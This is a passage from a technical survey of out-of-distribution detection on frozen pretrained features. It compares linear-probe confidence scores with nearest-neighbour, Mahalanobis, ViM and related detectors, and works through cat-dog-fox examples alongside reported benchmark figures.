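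Miyai and colleagues tried five other scores. All five helped the label-trained ResNet-50, but four made MoCo v2 worse. Replacing MSP with energy raised ResNet-50's AUROC from 80% to 90% but lowered MoCo v2's from 49% to 35%. An AUROC well below 50% means that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order, with acorns and toasters above the known classes. Only DICE, which drops the less important weights of the final layer, improved MoCo v2. It raised the AUROC to 64%, still far below the 97% it reached for SwAV. Replacing the linear probe with a three-layer network left MoCo v2 at 49%.

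CLIP gave similar results. With CIFAR-100 as the task, a probe on CLIP's ViT-B/16 had higher accuracy than a probe on a label-trained ViT-B/16 (82.39% against 80.32%) but a far lower AUROC on ImageNet-30 (68.04% against 93.42%). OpenCLIP, a reproduction trained on about two billion images, had an AUROC of 73.54%. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the ResNet-50s because CLIP's training images differed as well as its training method.

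### Does linear separability explain the difference?

Miyai and colleagues attribute the results to linear separability, meaning how easily a flat boundary can separate an OOD class from everything else. Learning from labels pushes images of a class towards the same features, so toasters form a compact cluster outside the regions where the probe is confident. Learning from images alone doesn't do this, so toasters are scattered and some land in those regions. Miyai and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of the decision boundaries, but they report no measurement of separability.

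Separability can't be enough on its own. In the previous section's three-feature example, a flat boundary along the third feature isolates the fox, yet the probe assigned a 95% probability to dog. A cluster of foxes has to be in the right part of feature space as well as compact.

An idealised calculation suggests why learning the label "fox" might put it there. Suppose pretraining gives each class a single feature vector, written μ, and places the vectors of different classes at right angles. Fit a probe on equal numbers of cats and dogs, starting from zero weights. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training features to the weights, so the difference between the two weight vectors has the form aμ_cat − bμ_dog. For a fox,

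$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot \mu_{\text{fox}} = a\,\mu_{\text{cat}} \cdot \mu_{\text{fox}} - b\,\mu_{\text{dog}} \cdot \mu_{\text{fox}} = 0$$

For a fox, the cat and dog logits tie and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.5, while for cats and dogs it approaches 1. Real networks place foxes closer to dogs than to cats, so the tie would be imperfect. But a network that never learned "fox" as a label is much less likely to place foxes near the point where the logits tie.

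Another possible explanation, inferred from the study's design, is that the label-trained networks led because they had learned to name the classes that the probe had to reject. If that were the only reason, their lead should vanish on classes that ImageNet-1K doesn't name. Miyai and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 probes on two datasets of such classes, iNaturalist and the scene collection SUN. The table shows the label-trained ResNet-50's lead in AUROC points.

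| Lead over | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 9.75 | 3.68 | 1.45 |
| SwAV | 14.72 | −0.14 | 1.16 |
| MoCo v2 | 26.38 | 13.52 | 11.16 |
| CLIP | 34.71 | 18.66 | 23.93 |

The lead over SwAV practically disappears and the lead over BYOL becomes small, so training with class labels probably accounts for most of both leads. It accounts for perhaps half of the lead over MoCo v2 and less of the lead over CLIP. With Caltech-101 as the task, CLIP trails by 11 points on a set of twenty ImageNet classes and by even more, 18 points, on iNaturalist. Miyai and colleagues point out that CLIP's web data probably cover iNaturalist and SUN too. That would make these images familiar to CLIP, but it doesn't explain the result for MoCo v2, which was trained only on ImageNet.

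### Sharp and blurred photographs

Miyai and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels wide for the networks, so these images were much blurrier than the ImageNet photographs. A detector could therefore tell many ID and OOD images apart by sharpness, without any information about their classes. Miyai and colleagues don't test for this, but several of their results are relevant.

Miyai and colleagues also scored inputs with kNN, which uses an input's distance from nearby training examples and bypasses the probe. With CIFAR-100 as the task and ImageNet-30 as OOD, its AUROC was at least 99.95% for all seven networks, including MoCo v2, so the features contained the difference that the probe missed. But with CIFAR-10 as the task and CIFAR-100 as OOD, both sets were equally blurred, and kNN reached only 77% to 84% on the four ResNet-50s, compared with 85% to 88% for MSP. They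 count CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar because of its low resolution, although it includes leopards and tractors, which are also ImageNet classes. CIFAR-100 also resembles CIFAR-10 more closely than ImageNet-30 does, so sharpness may explain only part of the drop.

kNN works well even without a difference in sharpness. Food-101 and Caltech-101 consist of ordinary photographs, and kNN still had an AUROC of over 99.7% on the first and 96% to 99% on the second. A difference in sharpness could explain the almost perfect CIFAR results, but it is unlikely to be the only reason kNN beats MSP.

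Using CIFAR-100 as the task may also have made some probes look worse. On ImageNet-30, the label-trained transformer led iBOT by 34 points and DINO by 33 when the task was CIFAR-100, but by only 2 and 5 when it was Food-101. MoCo v2 was still 25 points behind the label-trained ResNet-50 with Food-101.

A comparison of two scene collections gives more direct evidence. The photographs in iSUN come from SUN, but Miyai and colleagues used copies that had been blurred by shrinking them to 32 pixels and enlarging them again. On the CIFAR-10 task, MoCo v2 had an AUROC of 87% on the blurred scenes and 79% on the sharp ones. The other three ResNet-50s did slightly better on the sharp scenes. This is only suggestive because the two collections contain different images, but it fits the idea that sharp photographs raise the confidence of a MoCo v2 probe fitted on blurred ones. Blurring ImageNet-30 in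 the same way would test this properly.

### Newer feature extractors

Li and colleagues provide a comparison without either complication. They took the known classes from ImageNet-1K and the OOD images from ImageNet-OOD, so both groups were ordinary photographs and the ImageNet-1K labels didn't include the OOD classes. With MSP, a ResNet-50 trained on labels had an FPR95 of 77%, against 80% for one trained with DINO. For small vision transformers the order was reversed, with 80% for labels and 76% for DINO. The large advantage of training on labels is absent here, as expected if it came mostly from naming the OOD classes or from blurred ID images.

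Larger and newer models did better in the same test. CLIP's ViT-L/14 had an FPR95 of 69% with MSP, and DINOv2 ViT-G/14 had 56%. Using the maximum logit instead of MSP reduced DINOv2's FPR95 to 45%.

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes on the frozen features of DINOv3-Huge. With CIFAR-10 as the task and CIFAR-100 as OOD, an ordinary probe using MSP had an FPR95 of 3.7%, meaning it accepted 3.7% of OOD images at the threshold where it accepted 95% of ID images. Its AUROC must therefore be at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.037), or 91%. In the study by Miyai and colleagues, the small DINO transformer had an AUROC of 86% on the same pair. Many CIFAR-100 objects must be common in DINOv3's huge pretraining set, so familiarity alone doesn't make a probe fail. With CIFAR-100 as the task and house numbers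 as OOD, FPR95 was much worse, at 28%. None of these tests pairs blurred ID images with sharp OOD ones, which is where MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO did worst.

Marković and colleagues also show how much depends on the probe. Their own probe learns a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. It multiplies the average weights by the features to get a score for each class, and then divides all the scores by

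$$s(z) = \sqrt{1 + q\,\|z\|^2 + z^\top \Sigma z}$$

Here z is the feature vector with a constant 1 appended, Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights, and q is a small constant. The divisor is large when the features extend in directions the training images hardly covered, which lowers the confidence. On identical DINOv3 features, FPR95 fell from 3.7% to 1.6% on the first pair and from 28% to 18% on the second. The average weights also differ from those of an ordinary probe, so the divisor may not account for all of the improvement.

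### Does better accuracy mean better rejection?

The low AUROC of accurate probes seems to contradict a well-known result by Vaze and colleagues, who found that AUROC on unknown classes rises with accuracy on known ones. In their first experiment, which used three training methods on standard open-set datasets, the correlation was 0.95. All the models had the same small architecture and had learned only from the known classes. Some of this correlation may come from mixing datasets, since handwritten digits are easier than ImageNet photographs both to classify and to reject.

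Their second experiment avoids that problem by keeping ImageNet-1K as the task and varying the architecture. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. One vision transformer did not follow the trend, and Vaze and colleagues note that its pretraining had included some of the supposedly unseen classes.

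Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the correlation between a classifier's accuracy and how well it detects new classes. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the labels it predicts with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Cross-entropy training on unlimited data would produce a calibrated classifier, so they expect more accurate models to be better calibrated and to have low confidence on new classes. But low confidence on new classes doesn't follow from calibration, which compares probabilities with how often the label is right on inputs like the training data. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still give every fox a 99% probability of being a dog.

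In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues tested 25 frozen feature extractors on four pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Among the CLIP models, accuracy explained at least 92% of the variance in AUROC on every pair. These models differed in size, architecture and training data, but all had learned by matching images to captions.

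Adaloglou and colleagues obtained this result without a trained probe. They measured accuracy using labels chosen by a vote among the 20 nearest training images, and they scored each input by its similarity to the nearest one. Both numbers depend on the same distances, which probably strengthens the relationship between them. The R² therefore describes how well the features are arranged, and a linear probe can still discard the difference between ID and OOD inputs. With nearest-neighbour scores, a DINO transformer beat a label-trained one of the same size on both CIFAR pairs, the opposite of what Miyai and colleagues found with probes and MSP on ImageNet-30.

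When Adaloglou and colleagues did fit probes, on their largest CLIP model, MSP was the worst of three scores on all four dataset pairs. With CIFAR-10 as the task and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the gap was small, with an AUROC of 98.7% for MSP and 99.1% for energy. It was larger on ImageNet with a set of deliberately difficult OOD images, where MSP reached 88.1% and energy 92.9%. These probes did far better than the CLIP probes of Miyai and colleagues, but the model had about twenty times as many parameters as the ViT-B/16, and the CIFAR pairs again had no difference in sharpness.

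The studies' findings are consistent, given what each one varied. Vaze and colleagues mostly compared networks that had learned from the same labels, and Adaloglou and colleagues found their strongest correlation among networks that had learned from captions. Within such a group, a more accurate model usually has better features in general, which also help with rejection. Miyai and colleagues held the images and architecture constant and changed the pretraining method, which can rearrange the unnamed classes without much effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues saw a similar limit among their 54 ImageNet classifiers, where AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy for weaker models, but above about 75% accuracy it varied more, and the pretraining data had a larger effect. Accuracy is a reasonable guide to rejection when choosing between two sizes of CLIP, but a poor one when choosing between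 CLIP and a label-trained network.

### Doubt between labels and doubt that any label fits

Even a very accurate probe answers a narrower question than a detector needs to. The probability that an input x belongs to class k is a product of two factors:

$$P(k \mid x) = P(\text{known} \mid x) \cdot P(k \mid x, \text{known})$$

The probability that an image x belongs to class k is the probability that x belongs to any of the K classes, multiplied by the probability of class k if it does. Cross-entropy training on in-distribution images alone teaches a softmax classifier only the second factor. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the largest of these conditional probabilities in place of the first factor.

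A probe with two labels, "cat" and "dog", might give each 50% on a photograph of a cat beside a dog. The image contains only known classes, but its MSP is the lowest possible with two labels. The same probe might label a fox "dog" with 95% probability. An MSP threshold that accepts the first photograph must also accept the fox. The probe's probabilities may even be reasonable for a choice between cat and dog, since a fox looks more like a dog than a cat.

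Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from several of the thousand classes. They took the images to which human annotators had given more than one valid label and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, using four ImageNet-trained networks and DINOv2 ViT-G/14. The classifiers were much less certain about the multi-label images than about other ID images, and the AUROC for separating the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

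Because the subset was chosen for its ambiguity, the 0.6 shows how a detector performs when a task's photographs often contain several of its classes, not how it performs on typical ImageNet images. Photographs of kitchens or streets can easily contain several classes, and a detector based on MSP would then reject many images that have a valid label.

Classifiers also make the opposite error, treating unfamiliar images as familiar. When Li and colleagues gave ImageNet classifiers pictures of striped textures, which fit none of the labels, the logit-based scores were close to chance at separating them from ID images because the classifiers were as confident about many of the stripes as about real ImageNet objects.

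Li and colleagues found the same kind of error in text, using a classifier built on BART, a pretrained language model. The classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right on 96% of ID pairs. On pairs from a question-answering dataset, each made up of a question and a sentence from Wikipedia, the FPR95 was over 80% with every logit-based score. They report an even higher figure, about 95%, for sentence pairs taken from image captions. The caption pairs use the same three labels as the ID pairs and differ only in where the sentences come from, so this second result isn't a failure under the label rule.

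More ID data can reduce some kinds of uncertainty without helping the probe detect that a fox is OOD. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Like the probe of Marković and colleagues, this layer keeps a distribution over its weights. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary probe. Marković and colleagues prevent this by adding a little uncertainty to the weights at every training step, so that Σ never shrinks to zero. Their divisor therefore still grows in poorly covered directions after long training, but it grows for an unfamiliar breed of dog as well as for a fox.

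## How can unknown inputs be detected from examples of the known classes alone?

The cat-and-dog probe accepts the fox because it reduces each photograph to two logits, which leave out information that could distinguish a fox from a cat or dog. A detector can instead use the full feature vectors and measure how far a new photograph lies from the training photographs, which requires no photographs of foxes. Its threshold can be set on held-out cat and dog photographs, at the distance that accepts 95% of them. But distance can be defined in several ways, and without unknown inputs to test on, choosing a definition means guessing how those inputs will differ from cats and dogs.

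For example, suppose there are three features, with cats centred at (1, 0, 0) and dogs at (−1, 0, 0). The probe's logit for "cat" is 4 times the first coordinate, and its logit for "dog" is −4 times that coordinate. A fox with features (1, 3, 0) gets logits of 4 and −4, so its probability of being a "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸) = 0.9997. A cat at the exact centre of its class gets the same probability, even though the fox lies three units away from it, because the probe doesn't use the second coordinate.

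### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the known classes. It works as follows.

1. Run every training photograph through the frozen feature extractor, scale each feature vector to length one and store it.
2. Do the same with the new photograph.
3. Compute the dot product of the new vector with every stored one, and find the k-th largest.
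4. Subtract that number from one to get a distance, and reject the photograph if the distance exceeds the threshold.

$$d_{\text{kNN}}(z) = 1 - \hat z \cdot \hat z_{(k)}, \qquad \hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

Here ẑ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th most similar training vector. The fox's vector, scaled to length one, is (0.32, 0.95, 0), and its cosine distance from a training cat at (1, 0, 0) is 0.68. A new cat at (1, 0.5, 0) is only 0.11 from the same training cat.

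The score assumes that the training photographs cover the known classes densely enough for every new cat to have a close neighbour. It also gives all directions in feature space equal weight. With k = 1, a common choice, a single bad example can cause errors. If someone has labelled one fox "dog" in the training set, the detector will accept other foxes as known because they are close to that photograph.

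The search takes one dot product per training image. Mannix and Bondell (2023), in *A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models*, timed it at 0.15 milliseconds per image with 50,000 training images and 0.75 milliseconds with about 259,000. The detector also has to store the features of every training image, which is about 19 million numbers for 50,000 images and a small vision transformer that produces 384 features per image.

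### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored photographs with the mean of each class's features and a single covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The matrix describes how much the features spread around their class means in each direction.

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

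$$M_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad \text{score} = -\min_k M_k(z)$$

If the features vary independently, M is the squared difference from the class mean on each axis, divided by the variance on that axis and summed over all axes. With a variance of 0.25 on every axis, the fox's squared distance from the cats is 0 + 9/0.25 + 0 = 36, and from the dogs it is 4/0.25 + 36 = 52. The detector uses the smaller distance, 36. If the cats' features follow a Gaussian distribution, 95% of cats have a squared distance below 7.8. The fox is far above that, so the detector rejects it.

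Now suppose the second feature responds to grass, and the training cats and dogs appear on everything from lawns to sofas. The variance on that axis might then be 9 instead of 0.25. The fox's squared distance falls to 9/9 = 1, which is less than the average of 3 for real cats, so the detector accepts it. The fox's features are the same as before, but the detector has learned from the more varied training photographs that large differences along the second axis are normal.

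Mahalanobis distance assumes that deviation along directions in which the known classes vary a lot is weak evidence that an input is unknown. It also assumes that each class forms a single Gaussian cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape. The class "dog" could easily violate the single-cluster assumption, because huskies and chihuahuas may form separate clusters with the class mean in the empty space between them.

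With ten classes and 384 features, the detector stores only about 151,000 numbers, regardless of the number of training photographs. It can rescale a new input by the covariance once, which takes about 384² multiplications, and then compute the Euclidean distance to each class mean.

### Relative distance and normalised features

Relative Mahalanobis distance tries to discount variation that has nothing to do with the classes. It fits one more Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the training features without regard to their labels, and subtracts the distance from it:

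$$\text{relative distance} = \min_k M_k(z) - M_0(z), \qquad M_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top\,\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Kim and Yoon (2026) write in *MahaVar* that the method is meant to improve near-OOD detection. An input gets no extra penalty if it is as unusual for its nearest class as it is for the training set as a whole.

In the cat-and-dog example, the subtraction gives the fox the same score as a cat at the centre of its class. With each class's variance back at 0.25 on every axis and equal numbers of cats and dogs, the overall Gaussian has its mean at the origin. Its variance is 1.25 along the first axis, because the gap between the two classes adds to the spread, and 0.25 along the other two. For the fox, M₀ = 1/1.25 + 9/0.25 = 36.8, so the relative distance is 36 − 36.8 = −0.8. For the cat, it is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

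The two are equal because, once the features are rescaled so that each class has the same spread in every direction, the class distance and the overall distance differ only along directions in which the class means differ. Subtracting one from the other cancels all other directions and leaves at most K − 1, where K is the number of classes. With two classes, only one direction remains, so the relative distance discards almost as much as the probe does, but with a thousand classes it may discard nothing.

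Mahalanobis++ instead scales every feature vector to length one before computing the means and the covariance, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Kim and Yoon explain that normalised features better fit the method's Gaussian assumption. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, report that Mahalanobis distance worked on CIFAR-sized tasks but looked unstable on ImageNet, and that normalisation later resolved much of the problem. However, normalisation discards the length of the vector. An input at (0.2, 0, 0), perhaps a picture with hardly any recognisable content, becomes (1, 0, 0) and looks like a clear example of a cat.

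Kim and Yoon's method, *MahaVar*, adds a term to Mahalanobis++ based on the variance of an input's distances from the K class means. They noticed that a known input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas an OOD input tends to be fairly far from all of them, so the distances vary more for known inputs.

In the small example, the variance of the distances adds information only after normalisation. Before normalisation, the fox's distances are 36 and 52 and the central cat's are 0 and 16. Both pairs differ by 16, so their variances are equal. Scaling the fox's feature vector to length one shrinks its first coordinate from 1 to 0.32. The gap between the fox's two distances shrinks by the same factor, so their variance drops to a tenth of the cat's.

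Kim and Yoon report the best results of any method they compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their theory assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, which requires at least K − 1 feature dimensions for K classes. They point out that a vision transformer with 768 features can't satisfy this for ImageNet's thousand classes. Their CIFAR networks also learned their features from the task's labels, which pulls each class into a tight cluster, whereas a frozen feature extractor has had no such training on the task.

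### A logit for "none of these"

*ViM* (short for virtual-logit matching) keeps the probe and adds one more logit, which it computes from the features. It finds the principal components of the training features, the directions along which they vary most, and keeps enough of them to span a main subspace. The columns of P are these directions and c is a fixed origin. The part of a feature vector outside the subspace is the residual r, and its length becomes the virtual logit:

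$$r = (I - PP^\top)(z - c), \qquad f_{\text{other}} = \alpha\,\|r\|, \qquad p_{\text{other}} = \frac{e^{f_{\text{other}}}}{e^{f_{\text{other}}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}}$$

Suppose the class logits are (5, 1), as for the cat in the first section.

| Virtual logit | Probability of "other" |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 |
| 5.02 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.88 |

In the middle row, the virtual logit equals the energy of the two class logits. The probability of "other" depends only on the difference between the virtual logit and the energy, so *ViM* amounts to an energy score with a penalty for a large residual.

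*ViM* scales the virtual logit by a constant α, chosen so that its average over the training photographs equals their average maximum logit. A photograph of an ordinary cat can therefore get a probability of "other" close to one half, and a rule that rejects inputs whenever "other" is the most probable label would reject many cats. This value works as a score with its own threshold, but it isn't the actual probability that the photograph shows something outside the known classes.

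With a variance of 0.25 around each class mean, the main direction is the first axis. The residual of the fox at (1, 3, 0) has length 3, about five times the average for cats and dogs, so "other" scores much higher than either class. If the variance on the second axis is 9, that axis becomes the main direction. The residual then omits the coordinate that distinguishes the fox, and the fox looks like a cat again. *ViM* and Mahalanobis distance fail here for the same reason.

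The earlier method OpenMax (Bendale and Boult, 2016) also adds an output for unknown inputs. For each class, it measures how far the logits of training examples lie from the class average and fits a distribution to the largest of these distances. When a new input is unusually far from a class average, OpenMax lowers that class's logit and moves the amount removed to the "unknown" output. Because the fox has exactly the logits of a typical cat, and OpenMax measures distances between logits, it would leave the fox labelled "cat". *ViM* also uses the residual, so it can detect differences that do not affect the logits.

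### Results on frozen features

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) ran the largest recent test on frozen features without using class labels, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They fitted a single Gaussian to all the ID features and used M₀ as the score, adding a small constant to the variances for stability. They tested several generations and sizes of DINO. For the CIFAR tests, they shrank every image to 32 pixels and then enlarged it, so differences in sharpness can't explain the results.

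| Model | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-10, house numbers as OOD | ImageNet-200, SSB-hard as OOD | ImageNet-200, NINCO as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 86.4% | 99.7% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| DINOv3 base | 92.3% | 99.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| DINOv3 large | 97.0% | 98.3% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

The figures are AUROCs. ImageNet-200 uses 200 of ImageNet's classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets for it. People checked the NINCO images by hand to make sure they contained no known classes. The large model scored at least 15 points higher than the small one on both near-OOD sets, but slightly lower on house numbers.

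Progress from one generation to the next was less even. Among base-sized models with CIFAR-100 as OOD, AUROC rose from 89.5% for the original DINO to 95.2% for DINOv2, then fell to 92.3% for DINOv3. With house numbers as OOD, it rose from 76.1% to 82.9% and then 99.0%. Barkley and colleagues also report averages over nine dataset pairs, which rose from 96.1% to 97.5% and then 99.0%. But seven of the nine pairs were already above 99% with the original DINO, so the changes in the average come mostly from the two pairs above.

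Leaving out the labels has a drawback that these tests may not reveal. A single Gaussian fitted to cats and dogs is centred halfway between them, at (0, 0, 0), so an input there counts as the most typical of all. Under the ordinary class-based method, that input has a squared distance of 1/0.25 = 4. The label-free score is better at detecting unknown inputs that lie outside the whole collection of known classes than those that fall in the gaps between them.

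Barkley and colleagues also claim that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. They compared M₀ with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the ID features and uses it to measure how typical each input's immediate surroundings are. On ImageNet-200, the detectors' average AUROCs differed by 9.3 points with the small DINOv3 model, 3.7 with the base model and 0.5 with the large one. ReSCOPED scored higher with the base model, but not with all three.

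Two detectors are limited evidence for that claim, and Mannix and Bondell's results on ImageNet-200 are evidence against a broad version of it. They used kNN with k = 1 on the frozen features of the smallest DINOv2 model and got an average AUROC of 86.3% on SSB-hard and NINCO. The label-free Gaussian averaged 70.7% on the same two sets with the small DINOv3 and reached 88.7% only with the large model. Both the feature extractors and the detectors differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to each. Still, the gap suggests that a single Gaussian is a crude summary of 200 classes.

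Scaling also seems to help text classifiers, though less consistently. Barkley and colleagues tested the label-free distance on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which fall outside the assistant's list of intents. The AUROC was 79.1% with BERT, an older language model, and 90.3% with Qwen3-4B, a newer and much larger one. When the task was to distinguish film reviews from text in other collections, the AUROC was 96.5% with BERT and 95.1% with Qwen3-4B.

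### When training images are scarce

On medical images, Mahalanobis distance often worked less well with features from a larger model. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) compared small and base versions of DINOv3 and of a vision transformer trained with labels, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The AUROC of Mahalanobis++ was generally lower with the base model than with the small one. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix.

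Doubling the number of features from 384 to 768 roughly quadruples the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix, from 73,920 to 295,296, so estimating the matrix well takes more images. The skin-lesion task had only 1,535 training images, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and about 259,000 for ImageNet-200. Barkley and colleagues had enough images to benefit from the extra features, but someone with a few hundred photographs of cats and dogs might not.

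Di Salvo and colleagues use residuals differently. They train an autoencoder on ID features to compress each vector to 128 numbers and then reconstruct it. The residual r is the difference between the vector and its reconstruction. *ViM* would use the residual's length, but they use its Mahalanobis distance, rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is now the covariance of the residuals of ID images. A small error in a direction where the autoencoder is normally accurate can then count for more than a large error in a direction where it is often wrong.

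| Score | Average AUROC, five tests | AUROC, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.8% | 49.0% |
| *ViM* | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| kNN | 83.8% | 57.4% |
| Length of the residual from a linear subspace | 85.0% | 57.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 85.3% | 57.2% |
| *MaRS* | 86.0% | 59.2% |

These scores all used the frozen features of a small transformer trained with labels. The residual alone did far better than *ViM*, which combines a residual with the probe's logits. Adding an uninformative score to a good one can evidently ruin the result, although the two methods may also have used different subspaces.

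The averages overstate how well the methods detect new classes, because two of the five tests change only the appearance of the images, such as by using a different scanner or younger patients. Under the label rule, a classifier should still label those images. The skin-lesion test does involve new classes, since its unknown images show a different family of lesions. No score reached 60% on that test, and the differences between the methods hardly matter there. Either the features barely represent what separates the two families, or none of the scores could detect it.

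### Fewer examples to compare with

Mannix and Bondell tried to reduce the computation needed for nearest-neighbour search without losing accuracy. Their method, MoLAR, compares an input with a few representative training images, called exemplars, instead of the whole training set.

1. Group the training features into clusters with k-means, and take the image nearest the centre of each cluster as an exemplar.
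2. Add a small trainable network on top of the frozen feature extractor, and scale its outputs to length one.
3. Classify an input by applying a softmax to its similarities to all the exemplars and adding up the probabilities of those with the same label.
4. Train the small network with cross-entropy on these class probabilities.
5. Score an input by its distance from the nearest exemplar.

The classifier has already computed all the similarities in step 3, so the OOD score requires almost no extra computation. The table lists AUROCs on near-OOD sets with the smallest DINOv2 model.

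| Features and comparison set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, all training images | 95.8% | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| DINOv2, exemplars only | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.1% |
| MoLAR, all training images | 95.4% | 94.9% | 90.7% |
| MoLAR, exemplars only | 94.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |

The number of exemplars was 40 for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 600 for ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-200, the 600 exemplars did slightly better than the full set of 259,000 images, even on unmodified DINOv2 features. This is probably because images near the centre of a cluster are rarely unusual, whereas the full training set includes odd images that can make an OOD input look like a known class.

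Detection depends heavily on the choice of exemplars. When Mannix and Bondell picked them at random from each CIFAR-10 class, near-OOD AUROC was 89.6% instead of 94.4%. They warn that clustering can also miss a rare class entirely, and every image of that class would then look unknown.

Training a network on top of the features doesn't always help. Mannix and Bondell also tested CIDER and PALM, two methods that train a network to pull each class into tight clusters. On the near-OOD test for CIFAR-100, they lowered AUROC from 89.9% with plain DINOv2 features to 76.5% and 86.4%. Both had only the known classes to learn from, so nothing in their training rewarded them for keeping the differences between known and unknown classes. (Training the feature extractor itself raises the same concern on a larger scale.)

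### Combining a probe with distances

A linear probe and a distance score catch different inputs. *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman et al., 2023) compared the probe's maximum logit with the distance from the nearest class mean, both on frozen CLIP features. When the unknown classes came from the same dataset as the known ones, the probe had the higher average AUROC, 94.4% against 85.1%. When they came from other datasets, the distance score did slightly better, with 98.1% against 97.0%.

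Their method, GROOD, uses both. For each known class, it places the training images on a plane, with the class's logit on one axis and the similarity to the class mean on the other, and fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to them. A second, very broad Gaussian centred on zero stands in for unknown inputs. GROOD then scores an input s by the likelihood ratio

$$r_k(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{class } k)}{p(s \mid \text{unknown})}$$

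and rejects it if the ratio is below a threshold for class k. The broad Gaussian is another guess, since the method never sees an OOD input.

GROOD sets a separate threshold for each class so that it rejects the same share of images from every class. A single threshold on the logit that rejects 5% of known inputs overall might reject 1% of the cats and 9% of the dogs, and the AUROC would not show the difference. Vojíř and colleagues found such unequal rejection rates among the classes of CIFAR-10. Their remedy depends on the Gaussians fitting well. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class works just as well with other scores.

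With CIFAR-10 as the task, GROOD had an FPR95 of 13.4% on CIFAR-100 and nearly zero on house numbers. It did much worse when CLIP's features didn't represent the classes well. In classifying aircraft models, it was right only 70.8% of the time, and its AUROC on the most similar unknown models was 54.2%, barely above chance. Networks that Vaze and colleagues had trained directly on aircraft images reached an AUROC of 82.3%.

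Vojíř and colleagues also counted it as a success when GROOD separated photographs from quick drawings of the same 173 kinds of object, with an AUROC of 89.9%. This separation would be a fault in the cat-and-dog classifier, which should still accept a sketched cat. Distance scores respond to any change in the features, whether it comes from a new class or a new style of picture.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether it is possible to predict which score will suit a given classifier. They compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers with four ID datasets, and grouped the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance in CLIP's feature space. They ranked the scores statistically, since small differences in average performance are often noise. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD inputs, and scores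 based on the geometry of the features caught up as the inputs became more distant. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the best scores used residuals or reconstruction errors.

They then measured how tightly each network's training features clustered by class and how well the clusters lined up with the classifier's weights. A simple model used these measurements alone to pick a shortlist of scores for each new network. When trained on one convolutional architecture and tested on another, it reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score. Their metrics also penalise mislabelled ID images, so the score that does best on them isn't always the best at rejecting foxes. All these networks had also been trained on the task, whereas classes are usually less tightly clustered in frozen features. Claros-Olivares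 and Brockmeier found that gradient-based scores and scores based on the overall shape of the training data did better when the classes were less tightly clustered. It is not known whether their shortlists would work for a probe on DINOv3.

### Which directions matter?

The main objection to all these methods comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose which principal components to keep. Choosing them this way raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the choice didn't transfer to other OOD sets.

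Irrelevant directions can hide the difference between an unknown input and a known class. Suppose the features of cats are normally distributed with a variance of one in each of d independent directions, and the features of foxes are distributed the same way except that their mean is shifted by three standard deviations in one direction. A cat's squared distance from the cat mean is d on average, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A fox's is d + 9 on average, so when d is above 40, the average difference between foxes and cats is less than one standard deviation.

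| Directions used | Average for cats | Standard deviation for cats | Average for foxes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 97% |
| 32 | 32 | 8 | 41 | 76% |
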